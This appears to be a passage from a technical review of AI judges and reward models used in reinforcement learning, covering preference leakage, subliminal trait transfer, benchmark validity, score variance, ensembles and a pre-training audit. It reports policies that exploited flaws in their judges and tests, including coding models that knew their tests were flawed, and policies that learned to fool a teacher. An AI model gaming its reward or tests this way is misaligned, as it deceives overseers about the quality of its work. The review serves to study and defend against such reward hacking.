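Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, which it overrates by 5 points. A student that predicts the correct score for every answer would have an average squared error of only 25/10,000, or 0.0025, against the judge's scores, so training gives it almost no push to reproduce the mistake. But in the idealized model from the first section, a policy trained against the judge with β = 3 multiplies the odds of the overrated answers by exp(15), or about 3.3 million. If all other answers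 score alike, the overrated ones rise from 0.01% to more than 99% of the policy's output. A real policy would first have to produce such an answer during training.

A student that recognizes the right answer may find it easier to learn than the supervisor's mistake, which helps explain the gains from weak labels. A policy trained against a judge, however, gets the same reward for a bad answer whether or not it can recognize the answer as bad. The coding models in an earlier section could often explain the flaws in their tests and exploited them anyway. So the fact that larger students tend to copy fewer of a supervisor's mistakes is not evidence that larger policies would exploit fewer of a judge's mistakes.

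Training with a reward model has two stages. The judge first learns to copy labels, and the policy then learns to maximize the judge's score. Burns and colleagues studied only the first stage and left open whether a reward model that had surpassed its weak supervisor would remain reliable in the second. Success in the first stage does not guarantee success in the second, since the distilled judges closely imitated a much stronger model and policies of at most 8B parameters still learned to exploit all of them.

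### Taste passed on by a teacher

A distilled judge can also learn its teacher's preferences. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares 7B judges trained on verdicts from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was more accurate, but it ranked GPT-4's own answers too highly. Both the verdicts and the written feedback in its training data contributed to this bias. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to sound like GPT-4, whether or not that improved its answers.

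A large model can also pass its taste to a student trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of a 7B and a 14B model on each set of answers. The same three large models then judged the students. For each pair of judges, the team averaged a student's win rates under its own teacher and under the other judge, then measured the percentage by which the teacher's rate exceeded that average. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50%, and the teacher's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average.

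For the 7B student, the excess averaged 23.6% when GPT-4o was paired with Gemini and 16.4% when Llama was paired with Gemini, but about zero when GPT-4o was paired with Llama. The 14B student gave similar results. Large differences appeared only in pairs that included Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The measure can't show which judge in a pair is right.

The excess shrank as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. These figures are for the 7B student and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini:

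| Relation between judge and source of the training answers | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, so recognition probably doesn't explain the favoritism. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so their answers did carry traces of their teachers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove style or formatting cut the excess for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. This fits the audit in the section on length, where reward models favored the style of some language models over others.

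In these experiments, the related model judged the students only after training. The team came closer to training against a judge when they used DPO on each large model's choices between pairs of existing answers. The excess was then only 5.2%, so students picked up much less of the large model's taste from its choices than from its full answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the judge also scores the policy's new answers, might transfer more of that taste, as it did with bold text and lists.

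### What remains of the base model

Judges can also have preferences that no teacher gave them. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether that model's preferences carry over to the judge. They had ten leading reward models, based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based judges ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based judges did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. Two judges from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the other to versions of "Love".

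To trace the difference to the language models, the team turned around the formula for the ideal trained policy π\*. If training with some reward would turn model π₁ into model π₂, that reward must be

r(y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + a constant

They used a version of this that gives little weight to words neither model would write. The reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs they tested, with models from 1B to 70B. The difference generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger base model would not remove it.

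The team then trained their own judges from a 3B Llama model and a 2B Gemma model on identical data. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two judges narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Mostly closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen-based judges and the others. A small judge trained on a modest dataset may therefore keep many of its base model's preferences.

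No policy was trained against these judges, so it is unclear how much of the difference a policy would pick up. With GRPO, a slight preference for one value over another would matter most when answers are otherwise about equally good.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated scores

In the cases so far, the judge favored something a reader could find in the answers. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that has no visible connection to it. In the original experiments, a model told to be obsessed with cats or another animal continued sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes picked up the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general this effect is and attributes it to training with LoRA.

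A judge's verdicts can also pass its preferences to the model trained on them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy of the model judged them after being told to love a particular animal. The team labelled as best the sequence whose probability this instruction raised most, and as worst the one it raised least. Training the neutral model on these pairs increased its preference for the animal, and reversing the labels reduced it. The effect was clearest for cats and lions and weakest for pandas, and in some cases a second round of training strengthened it.

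This method isolates the judge's bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, which ordinary training doesn't do. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. The policies had 1B and 1.7B parameters and wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model with an added preference for one animal. Kim and Choi compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal.

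In 17 of 48 settings, the policy's preference clearly moved toward its judge's animal. The effect was small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7% between the paired runs. The animals named in the policy's own answers changed in only two settings. Removing only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed eliminated the transfer.

Kim and Choi explain the transfer with a version of the covariance formula. To a first approximation, one training step changes the policy's preference for the animal by the sum, over its sampled answers, of

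advantage × k

where k is how much reinforcing that answer also strengthens the preference. An invented word can have a positive k because the same parameters affect both the word and the animal's name. The trait spreads if the judge tends to favor answers with a positive k.

This condition depends on the judge and policy being closely related. Judges from another model family, and 8B judges from either family, still had a detectable preference in their scores, but they favored different strings. Their preferences correlated at most 0.12 with those of the policy's own model, and the team detected no transfer in any setting.

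The team also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and again had them score only invented words and numbers. The policy's preferences shifted at some point in training in seven of twelve settings, and its answers changed in four of those. In two settings, the policy ended up moving away from the judge's preference.

This kind of transfer is probably a minor concern when a cheap judge and its policy come from different model families. It matters more when a model judges its own answers, as in the self-training experiment on school mathematics. The experiments did not include a smaller judge from the policy's own family, a common choice when developers want to save money.

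## Measurements of a judge that predict the result of training

A developer choosing a judge can't do a full training run with every candidate, so they need a measurement that predicts the result with less compute. To test how well a measurement does this, researchers apply it to many judges, use each judge to select answers or train a policy, and compare the measurements with the results. Most of these studies record only the policy's overall quality, which can be high even when the policy has picked up a judge's bias toward long answers.

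### Benchmark accuracy

RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, gives the judge a good and a bad answer to each prompt. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the good answer gets the higher score, so guessing earns 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by pairing each correct answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. One part uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks that the judge's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among right ones. Leading judges scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

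The new benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 judges each choose the best of 16 answers from an 8B policy, and the judges' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers. They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the judges, all 8B models. The policy is an early version of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

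| Judge | Benchmark score | Policy with best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tülu, middling score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu, low score | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(The best-of-16 figures average a different set of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

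The benchmark identified bad judges. One trained on deliberately reversed preferences scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. But nine judges that shared the policy's base model and training prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.7, and the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Higher-scoring judges in this group did not tend to produce better policies. The highest-scoring judge overall gave the best result with best-of-16 but almost no improvement with PPO.

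That judge was built on Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Tülu starts from the same Llama base model, so the mismatch was between two branches of one family. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring judge and apply it to a model from the policy's own branch. They base this advice on three mismatched judges, all built on the same model, and don't explain why the match matters so much. Matching may also have a drawback, because they found that judges slightly favor answers written by their own base model.

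Earlier studies also found that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts the result of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive relation between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policy, and equally accurate judges produced different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the best judges on RewardBench tended to give worse results after training than judges ranked slightly below them.

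### Choosing the test answers

One problem with RewardBench is that a judge can score well on its mathematics pairs by preferring short answers. The good solutions come from people, who skip steps, and the bad ones come from a version of GPT-4 that writes at length.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a better design by first measuring how badly 14 public judges overoptimize. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the team applied best-of-n with increasing n. They fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues once to the true reward and once to the judge's scores. The degree of overoptimization is then

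γ = area between the two curves / area under the true reward's curve

If the curves coincide, γ is zero. With the answer key as the true reward, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the policies' quality after PPO. It also predicted best-of-n results, but this is less informative because γ comes from best-of-n.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per judge. The team therefore compared 16 tests that need fewer scores by how well each predicted γ for a 7B and an 8B policy. The table gives the r² for four of them.

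| Test answers | 7B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| A person's solution and a wrong one from GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One right and one wrong answer, each in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One right answer and one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three right and three wrong answers from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The best test design uses several answers from different models and keeps right and wrong answers similar in length and style. But the tests that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One test had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. In the stricter tests, the judge had to score every right answer above every wrong one, which suits best-of-n, where only the top answer counts. The share of right–wrong pairs that the judge ordered correctly was a better predictor for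 PPO.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for code and safety with nine judges and best-of-16 sampling. Their design again predicted results better than existing benchmarks, although it predicted safety results only weakly.

### How far apart the scores are

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks perfectly always picks the best of the n answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these by the reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time a policy needs for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

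Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. Judge A ranks them perfectly, while Judge B orders three of the six pairs correctly, no better than guessing.

| Answer | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Good | 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Excellent | 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Suppose a weak policy writes the poor answer half the time and the fair answer half the time. In the idealized model with β = 1, training against Judge A raises the share of fair answers from 50% to 50.5%, while training against Judge B raises it to 73%. Judge B's mistakes do no harm here because they are about answers this policy never writes. For a better policy that writes the fair and the good answer equally often, training against Judge A raises the share of good answers to 72%, while training against Judge B lowers it to 48%. Neither judge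 is better for both policies, but a benchmark that averages over all four answers would score Judge A higher regardless of the policy being trained.

GRPO's rescaling changes the result for the weak policy. If a group contains four poor and four fair answers, both judges give the fair answers an advantage of +1 and the poor ones −1. But the gap between the scores of fair and poor answers still has to be large compared with the judge's noise and rounding. If Judge A's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average advantage of a fair answer drops from 1 to about 0.2, and GRPO mostly amplifies the noise. If Judge A rounds its scores to one decimal place, the fair and poor answers tie and the policy learns nothing from them.

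Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8B policy and judges of the same size, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They also built a perfectly accurate judge with low variance by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. They trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate judge than with judges that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, some of these less accurate judges worked better than the true reward. In a longer run, the true reward of policies trained with the less accurate judges leveled off sooner and could fall.

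After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation makes accuracy look less useful than it is, because there were only a few judges and one was the deliberately constructed counterexample.

A policy can learn the wrong thing from a judge whose scores have high variance. Among four public judges, a 2B model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training against this judge raised its scores the most, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Comparing variances also requires putting the judges' scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

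### Ties

Prompted judges often give several answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang et al., September 2026) measures this in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards. Group uniformity is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. GRPO learns nothing from such groups. In the first section's group of eight answers, six scored 0.8, one scored 0.6 and one scored 0. The tie rate is therefore 54% (15 of 28 pairs), but the group is not uniform.

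The team varied how a judge gives its verdicts and kept the rest of the training the same. The judges had 3B and 20B parameters, and the policies had 1.5B and 1.7B. gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies on four sets of medical and science questions. Having the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, reduced the tie rate in all eight settings.

With the 20B judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made the judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings. With the 3B judge, ratings made the verdicts more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Neither accuracy nor the tie rate predicted both results. Plausibly, the larger judge's finer distinctions were mostly real, while the smaller judge's were mostly noise.

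Having the judge check all criteria at once saves calls, but it made more groups uniform in every setting and gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The 3B judge also became more lenient, especially toward criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Giving the verdict before the explanation worked best in 12 of 16 comparisons, perhaps because a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

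Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The 20B judge also belongs to the same model family as the grader, which helped produce the labels used to measure accuracy. Any preferences the two models share would make the policies trained against this judge look better.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. A lenient judge might accept every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones, while a strict judge accepts 60% of the right answers and no wrong ones. For both, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted (J in an earlier section) is 0.6. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the lenient judge is 68% accurate and the strict one 92%. If it is right 80% of the time, the figures are reversed.

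Training results depend on whether a judge's errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. When the weak policy learns from the lenient judge, only 38% of the answers it receives credit for are right, compared with all of them under the strict judge. In a coding experiment cited in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review, a policy scored 20.8 after training with error-free rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. These errors were random, so neither kind could teach the policy to avoid a whole category of questions or write a particular non-answer.

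Judges differ in which error they make more often. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones. Language models can also lean toward rejection. In another study, a 7B reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

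Across the 58 studies in the review, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts the result of training. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it. Above some level, further accuracy may help little. One answer checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates separately, on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. The review's coverage is limited, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few of the policies were larger than 32B.

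### Pooling several judges

If no single judge is reliable, a developer can combine several. Suppose a property appears in 10% of a policy's answers, β is 3, and five judges give the same scores, except that some add a bonus of 1 for the property. The table shows how common the property becomes in the idealized model.

| Judges that favor the property | Training against one that favors it | Against the average of all five | Against the lowest of the five scores |
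|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 69% | 17% | 10% |
| All five | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Averaging five judges' scores divides the effect of a preference held by only one judge by five, but leaves the effect of a shared preference unchanged. Taking the lowest score removes the effect of one judge's preference entirely, but lets one judge's unfair penalty set the reward. When the answers are otherwise tied, GRPO's rescaling can undo part of the benefit of averaging.

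The same reasoning applies to random errors. If N judges have errors of equal size and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

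Early experiments were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained groups of five judges that differed only in their random seeds. The judges had 7M, 44M or 1.3B parameters, the policy had 1.4B, and a 7B reward model served as the gold judge. With the 44M judges and a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, best-of-n selection by the average score still led to overoptimization. Selecting by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented it up to n = 12,500. With PPO, these two methods also needed a small KL weight of 0.01 (β = 100). A single judge needed 0.2 (β = 5), which held back the policy's improvement.

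In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and found that judges with similar test accuracy can choose different answers. At each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B parameters), they pretrained five copies of a small language model from different random seeds and made five judges from each copy. All 25 judges of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when each chose the best of 16 answers, two judges from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Judges from the same pretraining run tended to overrate one another's choices.

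Pools of judges from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than pools from one run, and both beat single judges. Some faults persisted with every pool. Policies wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. Eisenstein and colleagues trained all the judges for a task on the same data, so changing the random seed couldn't remove a bias in that data. The five-judge vote on former capitals failed in a similar way, although its judges came from different developers.

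### Using disagreement between judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied pooled judges to rubric-based training. They trained a 4B policy on medical and science questions with the same rubrics but five different judges, including gpt-oss-120b and the 235B version of Qwen3. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339 after training, depending on the judge.

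The judges also had different effects on length. Before training, 4% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit. The share was 16% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. A developer comparing only the quality scores would miss this difference. Since answers got longer with all four judges, averaging their scores should not remove the bias toward length.

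Averaging the judges' ratings did not improve quality either. Policies scored 0.296 with Gemini as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek and 0.307 with the mean of the two. The team then excluded answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, by setting their reward to the group's mean so that their advantage was zero. This excluded about 5% of the answers and raised the score to 0.347. The best score, 0.364, came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with the same rule. For that result, the team also replaced each judge's single rating with the probabilities it assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5, and gave more weight to the judge whose probabilities were more concentrated.

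Ignoring disagreements does not reliably help by itself. With whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, it gave a score of 0.295, well below either judge alone. Scores also varied erratically with the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no answers removed, 0.273 with 2% removed, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. These jumps suggest that chance differences between runs strongly affect the scores. On a separate science test with five runs per method, the best pool scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

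GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, but the pool also came first when a model from another family graded the answers. Liu and colleagues also warn that the rule may remove exactly those answers in which one judge correctly flags a danger that the other misses. For an audit, disagreement may be more useful for choosing which answers people check, though it can't reveal errors that all the judges share.

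### An audit before training

The measurements that best predict the result of training are made on the policy's own answers and separate different kinds of error. The procedure below is based on these measurements, and its sample sizes are only a reasonable starting point.

1. Take the exact policy that will enter training, after all other fine-tuning, and sample 16 answers to each of 500 training prompts. Score all 8,000 with the judge, using the planned instructions and threshold. Split them into groups of eight and count ties and uniform groups. Score some answers twice to see whether the gaps between answers are larger than the judge's own noise.
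2. Label about 1,000 of the answers with an answer key, with people, or with a stronger judge from another family that has different instructions. Calculate false acceptances and false rejections separately for each kind of answer and each kind of question. For known non-answers, calculate the exposure.
3. Measure length, formatting, stated confidence, agreement with the user and refusals. Among answers to the same prompt, compare the average score with and without each property to predict which way light training will move it. Read the highest-scoring answers as well.
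4. Optimize lightly. Keep the highest-scoring of the 16 answers to each prompt, then do two short reinforcement learning runs from different seeds, with the algorithm, prompts and KL weight planned for the full run.
5. Repeat the measurements of steps 2 and 3 on the new answers. Include prompts and system instructions that were not in the short runs, and compare early answers with late ones to look for habits that nobody thought to list. If an answer key exists, a short run with the key as the reward helps to separate the judge's effect from the effect of training itself.

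Step 1 samples 8,000 answers, about 2% of the 384,000 sampled in a training run like those in the first section (400 steps with 960 answers each). Two short runs of 50 steps each add another 25%. Smaller batches would reduce this but would also change how quickly the policy finds an exploit. Scoring an 8B judge on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while each PPO run by Malik and colleagues occupied 16 GPUs for two days.

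Labeling is likely to be the largest expense when there is no answer key. Estimating a false-positive rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points takes 100 wrong answers of one kind, so 1,000 labels cover roughly ten kinds of answer. A category with a dozen questions in the training set may contribute only a few answers to the sample, so a developer who suspects a problem there has to write more questions.

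The steps come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole procedure. It would still miss some failures. An exploit that appears in one answer in 2,700 has a 5% chance of being absent from all 8,000, and rarer ones are more likely to be missed. Fifty steps may be too few, since some policies trained with distilled judges began to fool the teacher on a large scale only after 700 steps or more. If the labels come from a model that shares the judge's errors, the procedure will mistake those errors for quality.

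Fixing a fault in the judge also makes earlier measurements outdated. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, fine-tuning a judge to reject known exploits greatly reduced false acceptances during training, but a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The policy also changes during training, and its later mistakes may be harder to detect than those in the audit. A developer can check for this by labeling new answers at several points during the full run.
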